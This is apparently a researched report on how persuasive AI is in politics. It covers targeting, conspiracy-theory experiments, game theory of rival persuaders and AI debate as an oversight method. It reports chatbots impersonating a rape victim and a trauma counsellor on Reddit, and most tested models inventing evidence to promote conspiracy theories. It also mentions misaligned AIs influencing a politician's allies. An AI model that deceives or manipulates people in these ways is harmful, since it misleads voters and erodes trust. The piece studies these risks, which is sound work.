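Tadepalli's other example is foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models described five, none of which gained much of a real audience. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But a company can only report the operations it catches, and clumsy ones are probably easier to catch.

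### Trust and false identities

Someone who trusts a chatbot gives it attention without being asked. A person who uses an assistant for recipes, rashes and tax forms may eventually ask it about politics, and Barnes's subtler route to influence starts from this kind of reliance. Chen and colleagues think chatbots will very likely become more persuasive as users grow to trust them and become attached to them. They add that maintaining such long relationships would also be expensive for a persuader.

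There is hardly any direct evidence on whether trust in a chatbot makes it more persuasive. Participants' average trust in Velez and colleagues' chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale over the four weeks before its stealth argument began. The views of those who trusted it then shifted by 0.060 standard deviations, and those of the others by 0.021. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be chance. Even if it is real, trust tripled a very small effect. Participants also used a university's chatbot for twelve weeks, partly for pay, so the study is weak evidence about someone who has confided in a companion app for three years. That person's attachment is valuable to whoever controls the app, who could lose it if users discovered that the app had been steering them.

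A persuader with no relationship to exploit can gain trust by pretending to be someone else, but merely passing for human does not seem to make it more persuasive. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, with 5,198 participants, chatbots that introduced themselves as human were as persuasive as those that introduced themselves as AI, both immediately and five weeks later.

Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. According to Linch, the accounts used GPT-4o and changed minds at a rate that put them at the 98th percentile of real users. The AI posed as a rape victim, as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. These identities hid the machine and claimed personal experience that made its arguments harder to dismiss. The researchers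 abandoned the study after a backlash, so its results never went through peer review.

The experiment still deserves some weight. Its subjects were ordinary forum users who did not know anyone was studying them, and the AI told lies that few laboratories would permit. Linch finds the experiment more realistic because of the lies, since people who use AI to manipulate others will lie too. But users of this forum have asked strangers to change their minds, so the result is not evidence about how to get attention from people who have not. A high rank among commenters also does not measure how far anyone's opinion moved, and many commenters probably make little effort. It is also unclear how much the lies contributed. Linch contrasts the 98th percentile with an OpenAI test in which GPT-4o's arguments ranked at about the 78th. In that test contractors rated written arguments, while the Reddit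 measure was whether people changed their minds, so the gap between the two figures cannot measure how much a false identity helped.

A persuader can also borrow trust by persuading the people its target already listens to. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* makes this argument about AI systems acting on their own behalf. Such a system could try to influence a politician's close allies, constituents and social media at once, and the politician might be unable to avoid its influence even by refusing to deal with AI. People have often failed to resist a belief when many people they trust hold it. If this worked, ignoring the persuader's messages would no longer protect the target. But the persuader would first have to persuade the allies, who also ignore most of the messages they get.

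### Tailoring the words and choosing the audience

Targeting can mean tailoring the message to the recipient or choosing which people to approach. Almost all the experiments are about tailoring.

In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that tailoring makes AI more persuasive. They had people debate online against either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the persuaders basic facts about their opponent, such as age and political affiliation. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had these facts, and about equally persuasive when it did not. A year earlier, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 use similar facts to tailor political messages to individual readers, and found that on average these messages were no more persuasive than untailored ones. Velez and colleagues cite that experiment and two others as signs that the effects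 of tailoring are modest.

Salvi's team tested conversations and Hackenburg and Margetts tested single messages, but this may not explain the difference in their results. Tailoring did little in the much larger project by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, which also used conversations. They tried three methods. The simplest was to give the AI the participant's starting opinion and their explanation of it. The second was to train models on conversations labelled with this information and nine further details, such as age, gender and party. The third was to use a reward model with the same information to choose each reply. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. A typical conversation moved opinion by around ten points, so tailoring contributed roughly a twentieth of that.

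Conversation may explain why personal data added so little. After a few messages, an AI can answer a person's specific objections, whatever their age or party. If so, data should help more with messages that allow no reply, but Hackenburg and Margetts's result doesn't support that. The subject may matter too. Velez and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by Tappin and others in which any reasonable message moved opinion on basic income, while opinion on an immigration policy clearly moved only when the researchers matched messages to people. For now the large project deserves the most weight, and it suggests that a campaign with good personal data would gain a little from tailoring its messages. The campaign would probably tailor them anyway, since doing so is almost free once it has the data.

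None of these experiments tested the choice of audience. Researchers recruit whoever is willing and assign messages at random, which is the right way to measure a message's effect but leaves out the decision campaigns care about most, whom to reach. Campaigns want people who will answer, might change their minds and live where the race is close. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimate that their best combination of methods would move people who start out opposed about ten points further than people in general, which suggests that the choice of audience could matter a lot. That gap is far larger than any gain they got from tailoring, although people at the opposed end of a scale also have more room to move.

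Better targeting could multiply a campaign's gains. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 1% of voters reply to a campaign's texts and that a conversation persuades 5% of those who do. The campaign then gains one vote for every 2,000 texts. If it could pick out a group that is five times as likely to reply and just as easy to persuade, it would gain one for every 400. Such a group may be hard to find. Velez and colleagues expect that people who bring up politics with a chatbot are mostly the politically engaged, whose opinions are the hardest to change. The people who could be persuaded may ignore the text.

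Campaigns are working on their targeting. The Wisconsin group sent its texts to voters it had identified as undecided. Republican campaigns have used Aaru, a service that simulates an area's voters with AI agents, to run polls and predict how voters will respond to an advertisement, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). The texting bots also record what each voter wants from a representative, and campaigns use this to shape later messages, according to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. In *Postmortem of AI ads* (2026), Javaid expects that the data AI companies gathered during the midterms will help them target future advertisements at very specific audiences.

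Equal access to models would not make the two sides equal at targeting. A national party with voter files and several years of text conversations can choose its audience in ways that a small group running the same model cannot. A defender who wanted to warn the people most at risk would need to identify them, which in practice requires similar data.

### Will the gap between laboratory and world close?

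Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks the gap will last. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Simon accepts the experimental results but calls persuasiveness the easy part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing an opinion they already hold is harder. Simon expects these difficulties to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, "for good and ill". The same limits apply to counter-persuasion. A chatbot that can talk people out of a conspiracy theory doesn't help those who never open it, and a correction has to compete for the same attention as the claim it corrects.

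Linch goes further than Simon and discounts the experiments themselves. On a broad definition of persuasion, Linch ranks current AI between a median person and a median professional. The experiments alone would suggest a higher rank, and Linch thinks they may even understate the models' abilities, because ethical and practical limits restrict what researchers can test. But Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to be happening in the world. Tadepalli attributes the mismatch to who takes part in the experiments. People who volunteer for long political conversations probably do not hold their opinions very firmly, and they tend to treat the AI as a trustworthy source, while a door-to-door canvasser has to engage people before they close the door.

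Real-world impressions are also flawed, because they miss persuasion that nobody detects. Velez and colleagues offer better support for the sceptics because they compared two conditions in the same group of people. The effect was strong when the conversation happened and weak when it had to arise by itself. So laboratory results can correctly measure how persuasive AI is in a conversation and still poorly predict how many votes it will move.

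The main reply is that the gap may reflect how new the tools are. Campaigns spent almost nothing on AI advertisements one election cycle earlier, and their first attempts were mostly videos, which are not where AI has its advantage. Chen and colleagues expect the risk to grow as it becomes easier to get many people talking to persuasive chatbots. Velez and colleagues also accept that opportunities will increase as people use chatbots for more everyday tasks. In their own experiment, a news item and a few suggested topics took only three weeks to nearly double the number of people who heard the argument. Without those changes, reaching as many people would have taken 11 more weeks.

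But the people who made those changes also ran the chatbot. A campaign that texts strangers can improve its lists and its opening line, but the voter still decides whether to answer, and will get more such texts as other campaigns buy the same tools. Better models alone seem unlikely to close that part of the gap. It is smaller for anyone who already has people's attention, such as the owner of a popular assistant. Some campaigns are trying to benefit from that attention without owning an assistant. A study covered in NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* advises them to write clearer web pages on each issue and to remember that chatbots often cite old YouTube interviews, so that when a voter asks a chatbot, the answer draws on the campaign's own material.

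## Is it easier to persuade people of truth than of falsehood?

If true claims are easier to argue for than false ones, defenders who correct lies will have an advantage over attackers with equally good models. Scott Alexander described this kind of advantage in his 2017 Slate Star Codex essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*. He calls a weapon symmetric if it works equally well for both sides and asymmetric if it works better for the good side. He counts violence, rhetoric and documentaries as symmetric. For example, a health agency can make a moving film about a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. He considers logical debate asymmetric because, done properly, it can only prove things that are true.

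Alexander says the good side reliably has the better arguments only when everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, which may never happen. He also says debate doesn't scale, because it is slow and works on one willing person at a time. Chatbots could solve that problem, since they can hold patient, evidence-filled conversations with millions of people, but they can also do this for someone who wants them to lie.

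### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversations with an AI model favour the truth. In four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, because committed believers and sceptics differ in too many other ways to compare. Each participant then discussed the theory with a model instructed either to promote or to debunk it. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence in every study except the third. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so the debunking model nearly always argued for the correct conclusion.

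| Model | Change in belief when promoting | Change in belief when debunking | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards (Study 1) | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o (Study 2) | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate (Study 3) | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Study 4) | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Study 4) | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
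| Grok 4 (Study 4) | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In Study 1, a version of GPT-4o that had lost virtually all its safeguards through further training promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it debunked them. Participants rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger and more informative than the debunking model's, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to the promoting model.

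Debunking did produce more very large shifts, moving 16% of participants by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for promotion. Promotion seems to have convinced many people that a theory might have some truth to it, while debunking seems to have led a smaller number to largely abandon one. Part of the difference may come from the scale, which ends at 100. Participants started at 55 on average, and nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40 points.

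OpenAI's safeguards made no noticeable difference in Study 2. Standard GPT-4o and the version without safeguards both tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, and they were about equally persuasive.

In Study 3, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This cut the effect of promotion by about two thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. Promotion became less effective for two reasons. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it did not argue for it. Often it began by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and in these conversations belief fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, it was 64% as effective as standard GPT-4o, which works out to a rise of between 7 and 8 points.

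Study 4 tested four newer leading models with their normal safeguards. Claude, Gemini and Grok usually complied when told to promote a theory, and each moved belief substantially in both directions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly did not comply. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%, so belief fell by 14 points. Only 3.6% of its claims were false. A developer can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions.

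### What people would post

Participants in Study 4 also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Truth had a clear advantage on this measure. After debunking, the proportion who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2. When Claude or Grok promoted the theory, the proportion who would post in favour rose by less than nine points, which could be chance. Promotion by Gemini had no detectable effect.

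Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. Debunking made people less willing to share false claims even when it had not changed their private beliefs. If real posts follow the same pattern, false beliefs will spread less easily than corrections. The posts were hypothetical, though, and the damage to a person's reputation presumably depends on the audience. In a group where most people already accept a false claim, posting a correction may be riskier than repeating the claim. Concern for reputation also has little influence on how people vote, because ballots are secret.

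### Truth helps people who already know something

Costello and colleagues chose people who were unsure, and arguing for the truth may have the least advantage with such people. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with one right and one wrong answer. GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 then argued for one of the answers. Across the conversations that allow a fair comparison, the models persuaded people who had disagreed with them 81% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 71% when arguing for the wrong one.

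The truth advantage grew with the person's initial confidence, from about 1 percentage point for someone who was 50% confident in their first answer to about 17 points for someone who was 90% confident. Nearly all of it came from people who were confident and right, since they were the hardest to talk out of their answer. The advantage appeared only in conversation. When the AI stated an answer without arguing for it, people were no more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one.

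Truth also had an advantage in an earlier quiz with money at stake, reported in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), though AI arguments for wrong answers still did a lot of damage. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised this by 12.2 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones. The drop was larger than the gain because most answers were right to begin with, which left more room for scores to fall. By a rough calculation, Claude corrected 41% of the answers that would have been wrong when it argued honestly, and changed 22% of those that would have been right when it argued dishonestly. The same calculation for another model, DeepSeek v3, gives 34% and 23%.

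Better persuaders may shrink this advantage. In the last of Jones and colleagues' experiments, ordinary people arguing with each other succeeded 65% of the time when their assigned answer was right and 33% when it was wrong. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, respectively. The experiment was too small to establish that the gap is narrower for AI, but a narrower gap is plausible because people argued worst for answers they thought were false, while a model given the same task can still produce a fluent case.

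Whether repeated lying makes a persuader less effective depends on whether people find out. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. An AI that had been wrong four times then persuaded them 61% of the time, compared with 95% for one that had been right four times. When participants weren't told the correct answers, the figures were 89% and 90%. Liu, Salvi and colleagues, however, found that people followed Claude less after they had kept a right answer despite its arguments, perhaps because they were being paid for accuracy. People rarely get a correct answer to check political claims against. Jones and colleagues are also unsure that their results extend to politics and ethics, where opinions are often part of people's identity.

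### Who accepts a truth constraint?

An instruction to be accurate limits a model only if the persuader chooses to give it. Someone who wants to promote a falsehood can leave it out, and if a model still refuses, they can switch to another or retrain an open-weight model until it complies. When everyone has access to many models, a liar can use the least restrictive capable one. GPT-5.2's refusals would do little to hinder such a person, because Grok 4 complied 94% of the time.

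Truth constraints are more useful in the assistants that people consult for themselves, because the persuader does not write those assistants' instructions. NPR and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested chatbots with questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse, which matters because people see them without choosing to ask an AI.

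Defenders lose little persuasive power by sticking to the truth, since GPT-4o debunked about as well when required to be truthful as when not. But training models to persuade has tended to make them less accurate.

Someone still has to decide what counts as accurate. *Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for truthfulness standards, acknowledges that nobody knows everything that is true and that any mechanism for judging truth will make mistakes. Worse, a government or party could capture the mechanism and use it for propaganda or censorship. The proposal therefore recommends rules against egregious untruths, leaving AI systems free to disagree on other matters. This seems sensible, but the rules would not cover most one-sided political argument.

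### How easily can a defender undo a false belief?

Costello and colleagues had to correct the false beliefs they had created, and the correction more than reversed the increase in belief. After a model promoted a theory, participants read a notice that it might have used fabricated information. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the whole earlier conversation and the persuader's secret instructions, and rebutted the false claims one by one. In Study 1, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its original level. In Study 2, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 below.

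The correction came within minutes, before the claims had been repeated, and from researchers who admitted that their own AI had misled the participant. Few real defenders could arrange these conditions. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the misinformation, and less well after a delay, after the misinformation has been repeated, or when it came from a credible source. A foreign government running fake accounts will not publish its instructions, and a defender may not know which claims a person has heard in a private chat.

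A correction may work even without the confession. In Study 1, ordinary debunking lowered belief by 12.1 points, nearly as much as promotion raised it. If debunking worked equally well on people who had just heard the case for the theory, it would return them almost to their original level of belief. Nobody has tested this, and such people may be harder to persuade. They would also have to agree to a second conversation.

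Corrections may need repeating as well. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* reports two experiments with 6,983 people, in which the effects of fact-checks largely faded within two weeks, though reminders made them last longer. Conversations may have more lasting effects. In an earlier study with a chatbot called DebunkBot, participants' belief in their chosen conspiracy theories fell by an average of 20%, and they were nearly as sceptical two months later, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Nobody knows how long an AI-induced belief in a conspiracy theory would last uncorrected, because the researchers could not ethically leave participants misled. If it faded as much as the effects on policy opinions did in the British experiments, persuaders would have to repeat their efforts too.

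### Misleading with true statements

A persuader can also mislead people without lying. Even when GPT-4o was instructed to be accurate, it raised belief in conspiracy theories, mostly by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. In the most accurate quarter of conversations promoting conspiracy theories, belief still rose by 10.7 points in Study 1 and 11.5 in Study 2, close to the averages for all such conversations. This suggests that false claims contributed little to the effect, though the comparison is imperfect because accurate arguments may be easier to find for more plausible theories.

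Logic favours the truth when an argument is complete, but paltering, or misleading people with true statements, leaves part of the argument out. In an example from Alexander's essay, tobacco companies sponsored accurate research into causes of disease other than smoking. Each finding could be correct even though together they drew attention away from cigarettes. A defender has to supply the missing information, which takes more knowledge of the subject and more of the listener's time than pointing out a false sentence.

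Automated filters would also struggle to identify true statements that mislead. When Jones and colleagues classified what persuaders did, their human raters agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category. If trained researchers often disagree about whether a true statement misleads, a company that labels such statements for millions of users will face constant disputes.

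Many political disagreements are also about values, so the defender may have no false claim to expose. Two people can agree on what a basic income would cost and disagree about whether the state owes it to anyone. A persuader who wants a country to leave an alliance could give its voters accurate figures for what membership costs and appeal to their wish to spend the money at home. Alexander expected the good side to have more compelling moral principles as well as stronger evidence, at least under ideal conditions. The experiments on truth and falsehood can't test this, because they need questions with a known answer, or at least theories that are very probably false.

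## Do opposing persuaders cancel each other out?

Persuaders who report only true findings can still mislead people, because they choose what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a criminal trial to calculate how much such a persuader can gain, even when the listener reasons perfectly and knows what the persuader wants. Adding a second lawyer to this example gives the main theoretical argument that rival persuaders protect their audience from each other.

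### One lawyer

A prosecutor wants every defendant convicted. The judge wants the correct verdict and considers a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so the judge convicts when the chance of guilt is at least 50%. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which forensic tests to order and what to ask the witnesses, but must report all the results honestly.

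Suppose there are 100 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty. The judge would acquit everyone without an investigation and convict 30 after a perfect one. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and also 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that half of these 60 people are innocent but convicts them all, because a 50% chance of guilt is just enough to convict. The other 40 are certainly innocent and go free.

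No investigation could produce more than 60 convictions. The judge's estimates of guilt must average 30% over all the cases, because if a result raises the estimate when it appears, its absence must lower it. If the judge convicts a share *p* of defendants, each with an estimated chance of guilt of at least 0.5, then 0.5*p* can't exceed 0.3, so *p* can't exceed 0.6.

The evidence does not make the judge's verdicts more accurate. The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases (30 guilty and 40 innocent), the same number as if the judge had ignored the evidence and acquitted everyone.

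Language models can learn to persuade in this way. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025), models tried to change an AI listener's stance by choosing what to reveal. Stronger models were more persuasive, and training brought a three-billion-parameter model up to the level of much larger ones. But the study did not test human listeners or include an opposing persuader.

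### Two lawyers

*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) adds a defence lawyer who wants every defendant acquitted and can also order any test. In the model, the lawyers choose their tests at the same time, but the result is easier to understand if we imagine them taking turns.

Of the 60 incriminated defendants, 30 are guilty. The defence gains by ordering a test that proves one guilty defendant's guilt. Only 29 of the remaining 59 are then guilty, so their chance of guilt falls to just over 49% and the judge acquits them all. The prosecutor responds with a test that clears one innocent defendant. Half of the remaining 58 are guilty, so the judge convicts them all. One of the lawyers always has a reason to order another test until no doubt is left about anyone, and the judge then convicts only the 30 guilty defendants.

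Neither lawyer wanted this outcome. The prosecutor alone would have got 60 convictions, and the defence alone would have ordered no tests, leaving the judge to acquit everyone. Their rivalry led the judge to the truth, so they did not cancel each other out in the sense of returning the judge to the starting point of acquitting everyone. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) found that most persuaders with exactly opposed interests end up revealing everything, even if their tests are independent of each other.

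The trial depends on strong assumptions. The judge hears both lawyers, draws the right conclusion from every result and has unlimited attention, so neither lawyer can bury the other's evidence under useless messages. Tests are free, and each lawyer can run any test that the other can. The lawyers can't falsify a result. They can withhold one, but this doesn't help them because the judge knows which tests they ran.

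The lawyers must also disagree about everything that matters to them. In another version of the trial, the defendant has confessed to terrorism, and the only question is whether the CIA obtained the confession legally or by torture. Both lawyers would prefer to keep the CIA's methods from terrorists. If they care about this enough, they reveal nothing. If they care somewhat less, they may leave the judge only 75% sure of the answer. Rival political parties could similarly agree to keep quiet about a donor who funds them both.

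Competition can even reduce what people learn. In an example from *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011), two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working for any given patient. Half of patients always buy the drug that looks better, and the other half buy it only if it will probably work for them. If neither company reveals whom its drug helps, each sells to 25% of patients, and if both do, each sells to 34%. But if only one company reveals this, it sells to 20% while its rival sells to 40%, so both keep quiet. Full disclosure becomes a stable outcome again if each company can also test the other's drug. Political opponents often can't do the equivalent. A government knows its own plans, for example, but nobody in the country it is trying to persuade can run a test to discover them.

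*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when presenting evidence takes effort or money, persuaders tend to leave the work to each other, and adding a persuader can make the listener worse off. When it is concealing or falsifying evidence that takes effort or money, persuaders are more open if the others are. AI makes it easier both to find real evidence and to fake evidence, so it is unclear which effect will be stronger.

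Two newer papers reach more optimistic conclusions. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) extends the theory to AI models and finds that competition can force them to be fully informative even if each person consults only one of them. This works if people choose the model that informs them best, but many may prefer one that agrees with them. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) considers persuaders who don't all know the truth. The listener can still make them honest by following a suitable, partly random rule for acting on their reports. Software could stick to such a rule, but few people could.

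### When people hear both sides

Real audiences fall well short of the ideal judge. In some laboratory games based on this theory, a second sender brought out more information, though not all of it, while in others competition brought out no more.

In politics, hearing both sides often divides people instead of informing them. *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), by the political scientist John Zaller, explains why. People who follow politics closely get more of the messages, but they are also better at recognising and rejecting those that conflict with their loyalties. Attentive people of all persuasions tend to move with political leaders who mostly agree, as American leaders did early in the Vietnam War. They follow their own side when leaders disagree, as happened later in that war, so average opinion may barely change while the two camps move apart.

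Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested competing messages in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). They studied frames, which are ways of presenting an issue that emphasise one consideration over others. For example, a proposal to limit urban growth can be presented as a matter of saving open space or of housing costs. They had one group of people rate the strength of each frame, then showed other participants different combinations. Strong frames on opposite sides roughly offset each other, leaving people closer to the views their own values would suggest. A strong frame had more influence than a weak one, even when participants saw the weak one twice.

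This result should reassure anyone who worries that AI will let the persuader with the most messages win, but the experiment showed a frame at most twice, and an AI could produce thousands of versions. A strong frame is one that people find compelling, whether or not it is true. If models can argue about as well for false claims as for true ones, opposing frames of equal strength may leave people undecided on a question that has a clear answer.

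### Debates between AI models

Computer scientists have studied AI debates to find out whether people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do by having two systems argue and judging which is right. They usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. This comparison is also a good test of what an opponent adds.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them whether scientific claims about the disease were true. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and in others a single copy argued one side. Participants could question the models, which had reference sources to cite. Debate raised the share of correct answers from 63.2% to 70.1%. When one copy argued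 alone, the share went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

The difference came mainly from participants with mainstream views, who ended up 71.1% correct after debates and 55.9% correct after hearing one adviser. Among sceptics the gap was only 4.7 points, which could be chance. The published figures for the mainstream group also make it possible to work out what an opponent prevents:

| Who argued with the participant | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
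|---|---|---|
| One adviser, arguing against the participant's answer | 61% | 78% |
| Two debaters, one on each side | 13% | 43% |

Adding an opponent prevented about four fifths of the damage done by a lone misleading adviser, but also almost half of the good done by a lone truthful one. The figures for single advisers are rough because they come from only 76 and 40 sessions. They still suggest that a truthful defender who has the audience to itself does less good if it invites the other side to reply. A debate helps the defender when the audience would otherwise hear only the attacker.

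A more recent experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used topics few people know about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that questioned a single adviser, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

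These results are encouraging but fall far short of the theory's prediction that the truth comes out completely. People were still wrong about 30% of the time after the COVID-19 debates. In the second experiment, their accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished not far above it. Combining several people's answers, with more weight on the confident ones, did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but discussing the debate in a group did not help.

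Carro and colleagues also had AI models judge the debates, and the results were much less consistent. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%, so it would have done much better by ignoring the debate. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that a small model on their phone could judge debates between powerful persuaders for them. The finding may not apply to an assistant that only warns its user about manipulation, because that task doesn't require judging the argument.

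The strongest models in these debates were the debaters, and the judges could not verify what they said. Carro and colleagues note that in earlier research, debate helped most when the debaters had a source text that the judge couldn't see. When judges already had the same information, debate did little better than letting them answer directly. On a technical subject such as vaccine trials, voters are somewhat like the judges who couldn't see the text. On a familiar one such as abortion, they are closer to the judges who already had the information, and another round of argument may not tell them anything new.

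### Does it matter what a model believes?

An AI can argue for either side, but perhaps not equally well. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked four models the same subjective questions, including moral ones, and treated their consistent answers as beliefs. The models then debated 145 of these questions, with another AI, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. All four won more often when they argued for what they believed. If human audiences responded the same way, a model's developer could give one side a small advantage without refusing the other side's requests.

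But the judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, regardless of which models debated or in what order. Developers train their models in similar ways, so the judge may have shared the debaters' beliefs, and this alone would make those beliefs easier to argue for. Another result counts against the idea that models argue badly for positions they don't hold. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being told where they came from, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

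When models could choose which side to argue, they often argued for the view they expected the judge to hold instead of their own. If two persuaders both tell an audience what it already believes, they don't provide the opposition needed to cancel each other out.

Nor were the four models equally persuasive. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its debates, while Gemini 2.0 Flash won fewer than half.

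### Separate audiences and unequal budgets

In all these debates, the researchers made sure that the judge heard both sides. Nothing guarantees this in a campaign, and voters might seldom hear both. Suppose two campaigns each independently reach 10% of voters. Then only 1% of voters hear from both, while 9% hear only from the first and 9% only from the second. If everyone moves equally far towards the campaign they heard from, average opinion stays the same and the campaigns cancel out. But 18% of voters have changed their views after hearing only one side, with nobody correcting what they heard, so voters may be both less accurate and more divided.

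The overlap would be even smaller for conversations. If each side's texts got a reply rate of 1.7%, as one campaign's did, about three voters in 10,000 would reply to both. The true number would probably be somewhat higher, because people who reply to one campaign are more likely to reply to another.

Now suppose that the first campaign has more money and reaches 40% of voters, while the second still reaches 10%. About 36% of voters hear only from the first and 6% only from the second. If a message moves opinion by 10 points and voters who hear both sides don't change their minds, average opinion shifts by 3 points towards the richer campaign, even if both campaigns have equally good models. The poorer campaign would do better to concentrate on the people its rival is talking to, but they are hard to identify because the chats are private.

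*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) suggests that competition between AI providers can make private channels to users less harmful. A single persuader with a private channel to each person can use it to tell people different things. If several providers compete for the same person, one that holds back information risks losing that person to another. This could apply to commercial assistants, which need their users to keep coming back, but not to a campaign that wants one vote or a foreign government that doesn't care whether people return.

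### Moving first

Timing can help either side. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman showed people competing messages weeks apart. The later message usually had more influence because the effect of the earlier one had faded, but people who formed a firm opinion when they saw the first message tended to keep it. Going first therefore helps an attacker mainly with people who make up their minds immediately. A late rebuttal can work on the rest if it arrives before they act.

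Speaking last was also an advantage in the 2025 debates between AI models. When the models took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing. The second speaker could answer everything the first had said, then finish without facing a reply. The judge was an AI, but human debaters also recognise this advantage. An attacker can gain it by releasing a claim just before people vote, when nobody has time to respond.

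The order in which persuaders speak can also change what they reveal. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that when persuaders take turns, each may withhold something useful for fear of provoking the other into revealing something worse. They also describe two news companies that must choose between publishing quickly and checking their facts. If both mainly want to attract future customers, both publish quickly, even though both would be better off if they both checked. Forbidding early publication makes this outcome less likely. Election authorities could similarly restrict new claims in the last days of a campaign, but that would also restrict true ones.

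### An attacker who wants confusion

Some attackers can succeed by creating doubt, even if nobody agrees with them. A government that wants a neighbour to delay sending weapons to an ally, for example, may only need the neighbour's voters to conclude that nobody knows what is going on. This attacker benefits if opposing arguments cancel out, so a rebuttal that only restores doubt fails against it, though it would work against one who needed to be believed.

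In the trial, this strategy would be useless. The judge reads everything, so an obstructive lawyer can at most reveal nothing, and the other lawyer can then reveal the whole truth. The strategy becomes effective when attention is limited. Suppose an attacker adds 95 inaccurate posts to five accurate ones, and a reader has time for only five of the 100, chosen at random. The reader has about a 23% chance of seeing at least one accurate post. Without the attacker's posts, the reader would have seen all five. AI makes the extra 95 posts very easy to write, and the defender can't solve the problem by writing another 95, since the reader still has time for only five and can't tell which are accurate.

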